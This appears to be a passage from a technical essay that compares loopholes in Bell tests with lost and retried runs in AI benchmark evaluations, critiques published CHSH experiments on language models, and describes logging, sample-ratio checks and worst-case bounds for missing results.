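Larsson and Gill wanted to reproduce the quantum maximum, S = 2√2, instead of S = 4. A source can do this by leaving out the delays in about 51% of runs. The experimenter then keeps 87.87% of the pairs, and each correlation has a size of 1/√2. In Larsson and Gill's own version, changing a setting shifts a pattern of outcomes and delays along a scale of angles. Their version also produces the correct proportions of +1 and −1 at each station, and perfect correlation when both stations use the same setting, so checks of those features would find nothing wrong.

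### How far timing can raise S

The limit on S follows from the fact that every pair has two outcomes, including the pairs that the experimenter drops. Suppose the experimenter keeps the same share γ of pairs at each of the four pairs of settings. Each correlation over all pairs is then γ times the recorded correlation plus (1 − γ) times the correlation among the dropped pairs, and the same is true of S:

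S(all) = γ × S(recorded) + (1 − γ) × S(dropped).

In a local model S(all) cannot exceed 2, and S(dropped) cannot be below −4. Therefore γ × S(recorded) is at most 2 + 4(1 − γ). Dividing by γ, and repeating the argument with the signs reversed, gives

|S| ≤ 6/γ − 4

for the recorded pairs. The model in the table reaches this limit, since its dropped pairs have an S of exactly −4. If the four shares differ, the bound still holds with γ as the smallest of them. Larsson and Gill prove this by showing that at least 4 − 3/γ of the recorded pairs would count at all four pairs of settings.

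The corresponding bound for lost detections, 4/η − 2, uses a different rate, η, which is a conditional probability that physicists can estimate from the detections alone. Larsson describes γ, a share of all pairs, as not so easy to estimate, because it requires knowing how many pairs there were. Larsson and Gill conjectured that their bound also holds for a conditional rate.

The two loopholes are easier to compare if both bounds use γ. When detections are lost, the experimenter can code each missing outcome as 0. This multiplies each recorded correlation by γ, so γS is at most 2 and S is at most 2/γ.

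| Share of all pairs recorded (γ) | Largest S from lost detections | Largest S from timing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 87.87% | 2.28 | 2.83 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| 70.71% | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

To imitate the quantum maximum, a local model has to lose 29% of pairs through missed detections but only 12% through timing, because coding with zeros does not work for timing. The experimenter can give a missed detection a value without referring to the other station, but a mismatch in time involves both stations. As Larsson points out, any value assigned to a detection because it lacked a match would depend on the remote setting, which the proof of the inequality does not allow.

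### Time slots fixed in advance

Christensen, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Coincidence-Time Loopholes in Experimental Bell Tests*, exploited the loophole in a laboratory with ordinary weakened laser light. They polarised each pulse so that a station would detect it at only one of its two settings. They timed the pulses so that detections were three microseconds apart at settings a′ and b′, and one microsecond apart at any other pair of settings. With a window of two microseconds around each detection on the left, the Clauser–Horne inequality appeared to be violated by up to 0.49 per presumed pair, whereas quantum mechanics allows about 0.21. The false violation exceeded 2,700 standard deviations.

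Experimenters can solve this problem by defining the time slots before looking at any detections. Each station numbers its slots and records whether it detected anything in each one, and the experimenter compares slots with the same number. A delayed particle may still land in the wrong slot, but this now depends only on the setting at its own station, so it counts as an ordinary missed detection and the lower bound applies again. A pulsed laser provides natural slots, as does the signal in an event-ready experiment.

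Fixed slots work less well when the source runs continuously, because two photons that arrive almost together can fall on opposite sides of a border, and long slots may contain several pairs. *Bell violation with entangled photons, free of the coincidence-time loophole* applied slots of 980 nanoseconds to the 2012 photon experiment of Giustina and colleagues. The violation fell from 69 standard deviations to 19, which is still far more than chance would explain.

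An alternative method made the window for a′ and b′ three times as long as the others and kept more of the violation, at 46 standard deviations. If the detections at a′ and b, at b and a, and at a and b′ are each within one window of each other, then those at a′ and b′ are at most three windows apart. The longer window therefore counts every pair that would have to be missed for the loophole to produce a violation.

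### Pairs of runs in an evaluation

In a paired evaluation, a researcher runs each item under two settings and keeps it only if both runs finish. If each run has its own time limit, the losses resemble missed detections, because whether a run finishes depends only on its own setting and the item. A rule that depends on both runs together is closer to the coincidence loophole. For example, an evaluator might cap the combined time of two runs, or keep only pairs that finished within an hour of each other in case the provider changed the model in between. In a CHSH test with such a rule, the limit for a local model would be 6/γ − 4. The evaluator could get γ from the log, but a physicist usually has no such record.

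Under either kind of rule, different comparisons can cover different items. Suppose an evaluator tests three settings, A, B and C, on three items, where 1 means success and 0 means failure:

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | missing |
| 2 | missing | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | missing | 1 |

Item 1 is the only item that both A and B finish, and A wins it. Item 2 is the only one that both B and C finish, and B wins it. Item 3 is the only one that both C and A finish, and C wins it. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

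Averages over one common set of items cannot form such a circle. If A's average is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's must be above C's. For any item with all three outcomes,

(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0,

and the same holds for averages over any set of such items. In the example the three differences add up to 3, because each comes from a different item. This is the same failure as in the CHSH inequality, where four correlations from different populations add up to more than 2.

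A few lost runs are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that in a test of 100 items, five items follow each row of the table and the other 85 give the same result under all three settings. Each setting then loses only 5% of its runs. A and B have 90 items in common, and A succeeds on five more of them than B, a lead of 5.6 percentage points. B leads C by the same margin, and C leads A. An evaluator who compared all three settings could tell from this circle that something was wrong, but one who tested only A and B would see the 5.6-point lead and no contradiction.

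Comparing the settings only on items that all three finished removes the circle. In the larger test this leaves 85 items, on which the settings tie, but in the small example it leaves none. Any remaining items may also be easier than the full set. The equivalent of fixed time slots is to use a rule chosen in advance to assign each run an outcome from its own log, whether or not its partner finished. For example, counting timeouts as failures keeps every item in every comparison, and every setting in the small example then scores 1/3.

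### Retrying until an answer is valid

Some evaluation programs respond to an invalid answer by asking again. Suppose that on each attempt at an item, a model gives some valid answer with probability v, and the particular valid answer x with probability p(x). If the attempts are independent, the probability that the evaluator ends up with x is

p(x) + (1 − v)p(x) + (1 − v)²p(x) + … = p(x)/v.

An evaluator who makes each attempt once and drops the invalid answers also finds x in a share p(x)/v of the remaining answers. For a given item and setting, the two procedures therefore produce the same distribution, with the same bias. After retrying, however, every item has an answer, so the recorded rate appears to be 100%.

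For instance, a model might answer "yes" in 30% of attempts and "no" in 30%, and refuse in the other 40%. Either procedure gives 50% "yes". If the model would have said "no" whenever it refused, the correct figure is 30%. Allowing at most three retries raises the apparent recorded rate from 60% to 97% but leaves the 50% figure unchanged.

Retrying does give every item equal weight, as averaging by item does, but it leaves the bias within an item.

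In tests of ability, retries can inflate a score. Suppose an agent solves a task in 50% of attempts, gives a wrong solution in 20%, and crashes its environment with a faulty command in the other 30%. Its success rate is 50% if crashes count as failures, but 71% if the software retries until there is no crash. UK AISI warns users of Inspect that inputs that trigger a bug in the agent get extra attempts, and so may have a higher chance of success. It calls this effect distribution shift, and advises users to check whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from the rest.

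That check can show that error-prone tasks differ from other tasks, but it cannot measure the bias. When attempts at a task are independent, the final answer has the same distribution whether it came on the first attempt or the fourth. Retried and unretried runs of the same task therefore look alike, even if the invalid attempts hid very different answers.

Retrying is harmless when the fault is unrelated to the model's behaviour. If a rate limit rejects a request before the model starts, the rejected attempts would have had the same mix of answers as the others, so p(x)/v is the correct distribution and the retry recovers the missing outcome. But even a network error can remove long answers more often than short ones, because a long answer gives the connection more time to fail.

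To calculate the real recorded rate, an evaluator has to count every attempt and note why any failed. When Inspect retries a run, it stores the earlier errors with the final run. If the evaluator retries a whole evaluation, Inspect writes a new log file and keeps the old one, so a full count needs both files. UK AISI also describes agent evaluations in which a few runs hang, someone stops the program, and the same runs hang again after an automatic restart. Inspect can end this loop by recording such runs as final errors rather than waiting for an attempt that happens to finish.

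### Infrastructure errors on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Each task comes with recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic's system had stopped a task the moment it exceeded these recommendations, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

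The company then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from the strict limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, the same harness and the same tasks. Its results for three of them were:

| Resources allowed | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
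| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Anthropic does not state how it scored the runs with errors. However, it describes them as failing tasks and attributes the rise in success mainly to the fall in errors, which suggests that it counted them as failures. In that case, all six configurations cover the same tasks, and the 6-point gap measures the effect of the resources on the whole system without a fair-sampling assumption.

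Fewer crashes cannot explain all of the gap. The error rate fell by 5.3 points in total, less than the rise in success, and Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Between three times the specification and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. The extra memory let agents use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages.

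Dropping the crashed runs would have changed the result. Anthropic gives differences instead of full scores, so suppose the success rate was 60% under both strict and tripled limits, and 66% with no limit. Without the crashed runs, these rates become 63.7%, 61.3% and 66.3%. The gap between strict limits and no limit shrinks from 6 points to 2.6, and strict limits appear to work better than tripled ones. The strict setup would gain the most because it had crashed the most runs that were going to fail anyway.

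The losses also depend on how a model approaches the task. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science tools, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and finish. Dropping crashed runs would leave out the first approach's failures and so favour models that use it.

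Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which a run stops. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

### Time limits and leaderboard rankings

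Timeouts caused most of the lost runs in the public Terminal-Bench results. *Terminal Bench 2.0* (simonw, 2026) tabulates 10,947 runs from 27 submissions, each a combination of an agent program and a model. Of the 1,718 errors, 1,596 were timeouts. On one task, compiling the game Doom for a different type of processor, 89% of runs timed out. The table shows four submissions with 445 runs each and what their scores would be without the errored runs.

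| Submission | Passed | Failed | Errored | Reported average | Average without errored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droid, GPT-5.3-Codex | 344 | 73 | 28 | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| Simple-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 332 | 46 | 67 | 75.6% | 87.8% |
| MAYA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 241 | 14 | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Terminus 2, MiniMax M2.5 | 188 | 92 | 165 | 42.9% | 67.1% |

Dropping the errored runs would put Simple-Codex ahead of Droid, and MiniMax 23 points ahead of MAYA instead of one point behind. MiniMax's 67.1% would cover only the tasks it could finish in time. Runs that passed took 7 minutes on average, while errored runs took 25, so the remaining runs would be unusually quick.

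The reported averages show that the benchmark counted most errors as failures, but apparently not all. Simple-Codex's 75.6% equals 332 passes in 439 runs, which leaves out six runs. MAYA's average leaves out all 14 of its errored runs, none of which were timeouts. Counting those runs as failures would lower MAYA's score to 42.7%, slightly below MiniMax's reported average. But MiniMax's average also leaves out seven runs, and counting those as failures would lower it to 42.2%, putting MAYA ahead again. The order of two close submissions can therefore depend on whether both are scored by the same rule.

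Counting timeouts as failures makes the speed of the computers part of the score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview explains that a model running on a slower server completes fewer steps before the limit. When Anthropic extended the limits to four hours and used corrected versions of some tasks, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1% and GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, widening the gap from 13.7 points to 16.8. Because Anthropic changed the time limits and the tasks together, these figures do not isolate the effect of the longer limits.

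The choice of harness also affects how many runs time out. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the Terminus-2 harness had 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent at the "xhigh" effort level, because of how Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish. In a comparison of effort levels, a harness like this could make extra reasoning look harmful if timeouts count as failures. If the evaluator drops timed-out runs instead, extra reasoning could look better than it is, because the slowest runs, often on the hardest tasks, would be dropped mainly at high effort.

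## CHSH tests run on language models

Two groups of researchers have calculated S from language models' answers and reported values above 2, which both take as evidence that the models' use of language does not follow classical probability. One group collected all four answers in every trial, which should make a value above 2 impossible. In the other group's experiments, a single subject answered for both stations, so S can easily reach a high value even when no runs are lost.

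### Four personas and two ambiguous words

In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) gave language models short sentences containing two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow". The settings were four personas, such as a surgeon and a bus driver. An agent called Alice had personas a and a′, and an agent called Bob had b and b′. The program randomly chose each agent's model from a pool of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI models.

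In every trial, all four personas read the sentence and chose one meaning for each word, without seeing a list of meanings. A separate model call then compared each reading with two meanings fixed in advance and coded it as +1 or −1. If a reading was unclear or matched neither meaning, the program requested a new one. For "chair", either the answer "furniture or leader" or a reading about the electric chair would trigger a repeat.

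Each persona therefore contributes two values, one per word. Agostino and colleagues define E for two personas as the average dot product of their normalised pairs of values. In a single trial, the dot product is +1 if the personas agree on both words, 0 if they agree on only one and −1 if they agree on neither. Their S subtracts E(a,b′) instead of E(a′,b′), which relabels the settings but leaves the bound at 2.

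The researchers ran eight experiments of different sizes:

| Trials per experiment | Number of experiments | Values of S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | two | 1.2 and 2.8 |
| 10 | two | 2.0 and 2.44 |
| 20 | two | 2.0 and 2.32 |
| 50 | one | 2.33 |
| 200 | one | 1.83 |

Agostino and colleagues call the values around 2.3 and 2.4 significant violations, but they give no standard errors. The largest experiment gave a value below 2. The average over all 320 trials is also below 2, at 1.98, if all eight values of S are positive (they list S without its sign). They caution that a value above 2 could come from one agent's setting directly influencing the other agent's answer. They do not report how many readings the program repeated or dropped.

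### Why complete trials cannot exceed 2

Each trial here gives all four outcomes, whereas a run of a Bell test gives only two. For each word, the combination ab − ab′ + a′b + a′b′ therefore equals +2 or −2, by the same algebra that proves the CHSH inequality. Averaging over the two words gives −2, 0 or +2 for each trial, so the average over any number of complete trials lies between −2 and 2.

The bound holds whatever the models do. S could not exceed 2 even if the personas read each other's answers or a person typed in all the answers. An S within the bound is therefore not evidence that the models behave classically. If S does exceed 2, the calculation used something other than the average dot product over complete trials.

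Lost runs explain false violations in physics, but they can't explain a violation here if the program drops whole trials, because every remaining trial still has four answers and obeys the rule, however unrepresentative it may be. Repeating an interpretation can't explain a violation either. It can bias the answers, as retries do in other evaluations, but the program still uses the final answer in both of the products that need it.

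S could exceed 2 if the four correlations were averages over different answers. This can happen, for example, when a missing answer removes only the two products that contain it and the rest of the trial stays in the data. If each correlation uses the same share γ of trials, the limit becomes 2/γ, as for undetected particles. To explain its result this way, the 50-trial experiment must have lost at least 14% of its trials for every pair of personas, which seems unlikely for a program that keeps asking until it gets a usable reading.

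The program could also have asked each persona again for every pair, so that E(a,b) and E(a,b′) used separate answers for a. Small experiments could then exceed 2 by chance, as in the four-row spreadsheet. Repeated interpretation would have a similar effect if one product used the first reading and another used its replacement. The published protocol describes neither procedure. It has one simultaneous interpretation of both words for each setting, and the repeats come before the coding is final.

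### The formula in the 2026 follow-up

The same group used a different calculation in a larger experiment, reported in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 32,700 trials from 32 models, using five word pairs, including "bank" and "bat", and four separate model instances with no shared state. For most models they varied three parameters that control the randomness of the output, and they ran ten trials per configuration.

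Of the 32 models, 25 gave enough data for analysis, with 1,621 valid grid points in total, each a combination of word pair, word order and parameters. S ranged from about 0.3 to 4.0 and was above 2 at 577 points (35.6%). Agostino and colleagues suggest that values above the quantum maximum of 2.83, found mainly in smaller models, may reflect overfitting. They draw broad conclusions, including that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can fully explain how it interprets text, and that safety filters that ignore context cannot be sufficient.

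The follow-up calculates E with a density matrix, a tool from quantum mechanics. For each trial, the program lists the four products of settings and scales the list so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, defines the operator that extracts each correlation as a "projector onto the corresponding component". E for a pair of personas then equals four times the average of that pair's squared entry.

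Squaring removes the sign, so complete disagreement counts the same as complete agreement. The scaling also forces the four values of E to add up to 4. Therefore

S = 4 − 2E(a,b′),

and a single trial can reach 4. Suppose three personas give the first meaning for both words, while b′ gives the first meaning for one word and the second meaning for the other. If the products are the dot products of the 2025 paper, the two calculations give:

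| Pair of personas | Dot product of the ±1 values | Ordinary E | E from the squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a, b′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a′, b | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a′, b′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | | 2 | 4 |

An average product of ±1 outcomes must lie between −1 and 1, so E cannot be 2. The trial is unremarkable, since one persona reads one word differently from the others. The squared formula gives exactly 2 when all four personas agree on both words, and 0 when b is the only one to differ on one word.

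Several features of the reported results fit this formula. The values for every model cluster near 2, as they would if the personas mostly agreed. No reported value is negative, and the largest is 4. Even random answers would often seem to violate the inequality. If every reading is a fair coin toss, a trial gives S = 0 or S = 4 with probability 3/7 each, and S = 2 with probability 1/7. These probabilities exclude trials in which all four dot products are zero, because the program cannot scale them. Ten such trials give an S above 2 in 43% of cases, more often than the models did.

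The 2025 results are also compatible with random answers under this formula. Random answers would give each trial a standard deviation of about 1.85, and all eight published values lie within 1.3 standard errors of 2. These values of S therefore neither establish that the models answered at random nor rule it out.

Published sources do not establish that the squared formula produced the high values. The 2025 paper describes the ordinary average, and the later version of the follow-up does not define the operator. Agostino's *Quantum Semantic Toolkit (QSTK)*, the documentation for the group's software, describes options for both direct averaging and the density matrix. Anyone with the stored trials could settle this by recalculating S with direct averaging. If every value then falls to 2 or below, the normalisation was responsible.

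### What the record shows about excluded trials

The first version of the follow-up states that the calculation uses only complete trials, and that 8 of its 24 models "returned too few parseable responses". The later version adds that readings outside the two main meanings made up less than 1% of trials. Neither version reports how many trials were incomplete, how they were spread over the personas, or how much data a model needed to be included. The example program in the toolkit's documentation keeps a trial only if all four outcomes are present and logs nothing about the trials it discards.

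The published totals suggest that the analysis may have excluded a large share of the trials. At ten trials each, 1,621 grid points account for 16,210 trials, about half of the 32,700 collected. Some configurations may have had more than ten trials, in which case the analysis used more of the data. The number of grid points per model also ranged from 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 325 for Qwen3 0.6B.

Individual values of S also suggest that some averages cover fewer than ten complete trials. Each complete trial contributes a multiple of 2 under either formula, so an average over ten must be a multiple of 0.2. But the first version lists values of 3.25 and 2.22 for Gemma3 12B. If at most ten trials were averaged, 3.25 requires eight trials and 2.22 requires nine.

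The same arithmetic applies to three of the 2025 experiments:

| Trials reported | S | Number of complete trials that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.44 | 9 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 19 |
| 50 | 2.327 | 49 |

In each case, no other number up to the reported total gives the published value. One trial may have failed in each experiment, the program may have been unable to scale it, or the trial counter may have been off by one. The published values alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

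Excluding trials in this way could distort the follow-up's comparisons between models and parameter settings, although it would not explain an S above 2. For example, if high randomness makes a model's answers harder to parse, the remaining answers at that setting may come mainly from the easiest sentences. Readers would need the recorded rate for each configuration to judge how serious the distortion is.

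### Choosing a whole sentence

The other group, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), used a test that does not have four answers per trial. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, they asked for a good example of "The Animal Acts", where the act is making a sound. The left setting limits the animals to horse and bear (a) or tiger and cat (a′). The right setting limits the sounds to growls and whinnies (b) or snorts and meows (b′). For each pair of settings, the subject chooses one of four sentences, such as "The Horse Whinnies". Horse, tiger, growls and snorts count as +1, and the other words as −1.

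In an earlier study, 81 people had answered these questions. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 81 answers to each question, using two prompts. One encouraged imagination and unconventional thinking, and the other omitted this instruction. The journal version, *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2026), names the models as GPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

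| Subject | S | Tiger chosen when the sounds are growls and whinnies | Tiger chosen when the sounds are snorts and meows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 | 86% | 23% |
| ChatGPT, exploratory prompt | 2.25 | 62% | 15% |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 | 78% | 4% |
| Gemini, exploratory prompt | 2.12 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini, neutral prompt | 4.00 | not reported | not reported |

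Lost runs are not the obvious explanation for these values, because the published shares for both the people and ChatGPT correspond to exactly 81 answers for every pair of settings. The test also allows only four possible answers, which leaves little room for unclear readings.

The last two columns suggest a simpler cause. The choice of animal depends heavily on which sounds are available, because a tiger growls but a cat meows. This violates no-signalling, the condition that the setting on one side doesn't influence the result on the other. The violation occurs because one subject sees both settings and chooses both words together. This is similar to two stations that communicate, which can reach S = 4 without any quantum effect.

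A subject can reach the maximum, S = 4, just by giving sensible answers. Aerts and colleagues calculate S by adding three of the correlations and subtracting the fourth, E(a,b). If a subject always chooses "The Horse Whinnies", "The Tiger Growls", "The Horse Snorts" and "The Cat Meows", E(a,b) is −1 and the other three correlations are +1, so S = 4. Both models also reached 4 when the researchers led them through the questions in a conversation.

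Δ measures the size of the influence as the sum, over the four settings, of how far the average outcome moves when the other side's setting changes. To move an average by d, at least a share d/2 of the outcomes must change sign, and each change alters a product by 2. An otherwise local model with no more influence than these shifts require can therefore have an S of at most 2 + Δ. Δ is 3.78 for the 81 people, 3.75 for ChatGPT with the exploratory prompt and 4.49 for ChatGPT with the neutral one. S cannot be larger than 4, so it could not exceed the limit in any of the three cases.

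### What the values mean

Aerts and colleagues use "entanglement" to describe how words behave differently in combination than they do alone. Following the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, they argue that S above 2 reveals a non-classical probability model, in which no single joint distribution covers all the outcomes. They do not claim that signals travel faster than light between parts of a model. They regard no-signalling as essential for a claim about distant particles, but not for one about how meaning is organised in language.

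No joint distribution of the four outcomes a, a′, b and b′ can reproduce these answers. This is clear without calculating S, because the same variable cannot equal "tiger" 78% of the time in one question and 4% of the time in another. A classical distribution can reproduce every table exactly if it uses a separate variable for the choice between tiger and cat in each question. The data therefore show that the answers depend on context, which is a much weaker conclusion than that classical probability has failed.

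Sienicki reached a similar view in January 2026, in a comment on the first version of the paper. He objected that the prompt influences the model's internal state, and he also criticised the description of S = 4 as "much stronger entanglement". A value of 4 is above the quantum maximum, so it cannot represent a stronger degree of ordinary quantum entanglement. He recommended either presenting the results as evidence of contextuality in the responses or adopting a theory that goes beyond quantum mechanics.

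Sienicki also questioned the statistics for the 81 people. The researchers had used a t-test to compare S with 2 and reported p = 0.0171. A t-test needs individual measurements, but the paper's S comes from the combined answers to four questions. He suggested calculating a separate S for each participant, or estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the answers.

The uncertainty matters more for ChatGPT with the exploratory prompt, where S was 2.25. If the 81 answers to each question were independent, the standard error of S would be about 0.17, so 2.25 would be only about 1.5 standard errors above 2. The answers were probably not independent, because the researchers collected them in eight sessions and asked each model for many repetitions within a session. Earlier answers in a session may make a model more likely to repeat a choice or to avoid it.

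### Requirements for a sound test

Sienicki lists what a test closer to a Bell experiment would need: isolated model instances for the two sides, settings chosen at random from outside, repeated trials under controlled conditions, and estimates of uncertainty. The problems in the two sets of experiments make these requirements more specific:

- Each side is a separate model instance that sees only its own setting. Both may receive the same sentence or other shared information, but neither can see the other's prompt or answer.
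- A random-number generator picks one setting for each side in every trial, independently of the shared information. Each side then gives one answer. Collecting all four answers would guarantee an S of at most 2.
- The researchers fix the coding rule and the formula for E in advance, and publish S from direct averaging.
- The program logs every attempt before it sends the prompt, including calls to the model that codes the answers, and keeps every reading that it later replaces.
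- The report states the recorded rate for each pair of settings and codes missing answers by a rule that does not depend on the other side.

Readers need the recorded rate to know which limit applies to the recorded pairs. If each side has an answer in at least 95% of the trials in which the other does, a local model can reach an S of 2.21, so 2.15 would not be a violation. Readers also need the number of trials to judge the standard error of S. It is at most 0.1 with 400 recorded trials for each pair of settings, but with ten it can be as high as 0.63, which is larger than most violations reported so far.

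Researchers should also check whether each side's average answer changes with the other side's setting. A clear change would mean that information leaked between the instances or that there was a selection effect. Two isolated programs on ordinary computers form a local model by construction, so a sound test should not produce an S above 2 except by chance. The test would therefore be more useful for finding faults in an evaluation pipeline than for detecting quantum structure in language.

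## Testing, bounding and correcting for lost runs

An evaluator who knows how many runs each setting lost can check whether the losses are uneven, work out how far they could have moved the result, and sometimes correct for them. Without a logged count of attempted runs, the evaluator can't calculate the recorded rate or the bounds and weights described below.

### Logging every attempt

The simplest safeguard is to write a row to the log before each model call, identifying the run, the item, the setting and the attempt number. The program adds the result when the run ends. If the run crashes, its row stays in the log with no result, whereas a program that logs only finished runs leaves no trace of the crash. The row serves the same purpose as the signal in an event-ready Bell test.

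Website sign-up logs often lack such a row. Lindon and Malek (2020) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that a visitor who signs up triggers a log entry, but one who leaves triggers nothing. The analyst has to choose a waiting time and count everyone who has not signed up by then as a failure, so the result can depend on that choice.

Each attempt should end with exactly one status. The table shows a possible log for the earlier example of a coding agent that takes shortcuts. The causes listed for the 330 lost runs are invented.

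| Status | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused by the model | 0 | 10 |
| Blocked by the provider | 0 | 5 |
| Timed out | 0 | 260 |
| Crashed | 0 | 35 |
| Unreadable answer | 0 | 15 |
| Ungraded | 0 | 5 |
| Scored | 1,000 | 670 |

The number of attempts should come from the rows written before the calls, not from adding up the other lines. Any run that vanished then shows up as a difference between the two totals. If the evaluation scores some lost runs, for instance by counting timeouts as failures, they become recorded runs, but giving them their own line still lets readers undo that choice.

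Inspect's reason codes cover several of these causes, but they are optional, and UK AISI warns that a missing code does not mean that scoring succeeded. A scoring program can also return no score, and the count of unscored runs then omits that run. When an evaluation uses several scoring programs, a run can have a score from one and an error from another, so each reported statistic needs its own table.

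Each automatic retry also needs its own row in the log. If a request to the judge fails and causes a scoring error, Inspect can rerun the whole task, including generating the tested model's answer. A grading fault then replaces one answer with another, and the evaluator can compare them only if the log contains both attempts.

### Testing whether settings lose runs equally

Companies routinely check for uneven losses in A/B tests, which show each user one of two versions of a product at random. If the numbers of users in the data differ from the planned split by more than chance would explain, the test has a sample ratio mismatch. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's tests have one. Microsoft checks for a mismatch before it shows anyone the results, and treats a p-value below 0.0005 as a failure.

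One failed check came from the news site MSN, which had increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some users clicked through the longer carousel so actively that a bot-detection program removed them from the data. When the team corrected this, the result reversed. Microsoft concludes that missing users are often those the change affected most.

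*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* gives the usual formula. For each version, take the difference between the observed and expected number of users, square it, and divide by the expected number. The sum over both versions is a chi-squared statistic. In the shortcut example, an equal split of the 1,670 recorded runs would give 835 for each effort level, so the statistic is

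(1,000 − 835)²/835 + (670 − 835)²/835 = 65.2,

which rules out chance.

An evaluator who has logged every attempt can use a more sensitive test, which compares recorded and lost runs under each setting in a two-by-two table. For the shortcut example, its chi-squared statistic is 395. The added sensitivity matters most when losses are small. If two settings record 990 and 950 of 1,000 attempted runs each, the test for a sample ratio mismatch gives a statistic of 0.8, which is consistent with chance. The two-by-two table gives 27.5, because 50 losses is far more than 10. Chance would produce a value that large less than once in a million experiments.

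Both tests assume that runs are independent. For Llama's refusals in the audit by Kashif and colleagues, 43 of 60 against 20 of 60, the two-by-two statistic is 17.7. But each prompt appeared in two versions, and a model that refuses one may well refuse the other. To allow for this, the researchers calculated their interval by resampling whole prompts, keeping all responses to each prompt together. The problem can be much bigger when prompts are repeated. Didenko and colleagues collected at least 6,338 usable answers from each model, but repeated answers to a dilemma were so alike that a model's full set typically carried only as much information as 227 independent answers. If all 30 runs of a dilemma fail for the same reason, they should not count as 30 independent failures.

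An ordinary chi-squared test also has its stated error rate only if the evaluator performs it once. In a long and expensive evaluation, the evaluator would do better to notice a fault early. Lindon and Malek offer a test that can be repeated after every new result. It calculates the odds that recorded runs are arriving in some ratio other than the planned one. If the planned ratio is correct, the odds have at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often someone checks. If recorded runs arrived in a ratio of 1,000 to 670, the odds would pass 20 after about 300 runs.

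High-effort runs take longer, though, so early in an evaluation they would be underrepresented even if none were lost. To avoid a false alarm, the evaluator should count runs in the order they started, and only after their time limits have passed.

Finding the cause of a mismatch is usually harder than detecting it. Microsoft starts by repeating the test within segments, such as the users of one browser, because a fault often affects only some segments. An evaluator could repeat the test within each topic, provider or harness.

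### What the test can and cannot establish

A failed test refutes the strict form of fair sampling, in which the recorded rate is the same under every setting, but it does not refute factorised loss. To test for factorised loss, the evaluator has to split the runs by item and check whether the recorded rate changes between settings by the same proportion for every item.

Orsucci and colleagues give a similar condition for experiments with two stations, which also applies to two judges of the same responses. Suppose that under one version of its instructions, judge B gives a verdict on 80% of the responses that judge A flags and 60% of those that A passes. If a second version halves both rates, to 40% and 30%, the losses are compatible with factorised loss. If it leaves the first rate at 80% and halves the second to 30%, they are not. Under the strong form of fair sampling, how often B gives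 a verdict could not depend on A's verdict.

Passing all of these checks does not establish fair sampling. The one-sided guessing model passes them and still gives S = 4 on the recorded pairs. Orsucci and colleagues explain that fair sampling is a claim about what devices without losses would have shown, so no one can verify it from outcomes alone. The earlier equal-rates example, with 800 recorded runs under each setting, also gives a chi-squared statistic of zero, although its apparent doubling of shortcuts is false.

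Physicists can measure a detector's efficiency by sending it particles in known states. Evaluators can also test their equipment this way, by sending stored responses with known outcomes through the answer parser and the judge to see which ones fail to produce a result. If the judge returns no verdict on 2% of harmless responses and 15% of harmful ones, its losses depend on the outcome. This method tests only the parts of the pipeline that come after the model, so it cannot show what a model would have written instead of a refusal.

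### Worst-case bounds

When the cause of the losses is uncertain, the evaluator can calculate the range of results that the missing outcomes allow. Let R be the share of attempted runs that were recorded under a setting, and p the share of recorded runs that show a behaviour. The behaviour's share among all attempted runs is R × p if none of the lost runs showed it, and R × p + (1 − R) if all of them did. The true share lies between these values, and the width of the range is 1 − R, the share of runs lost.

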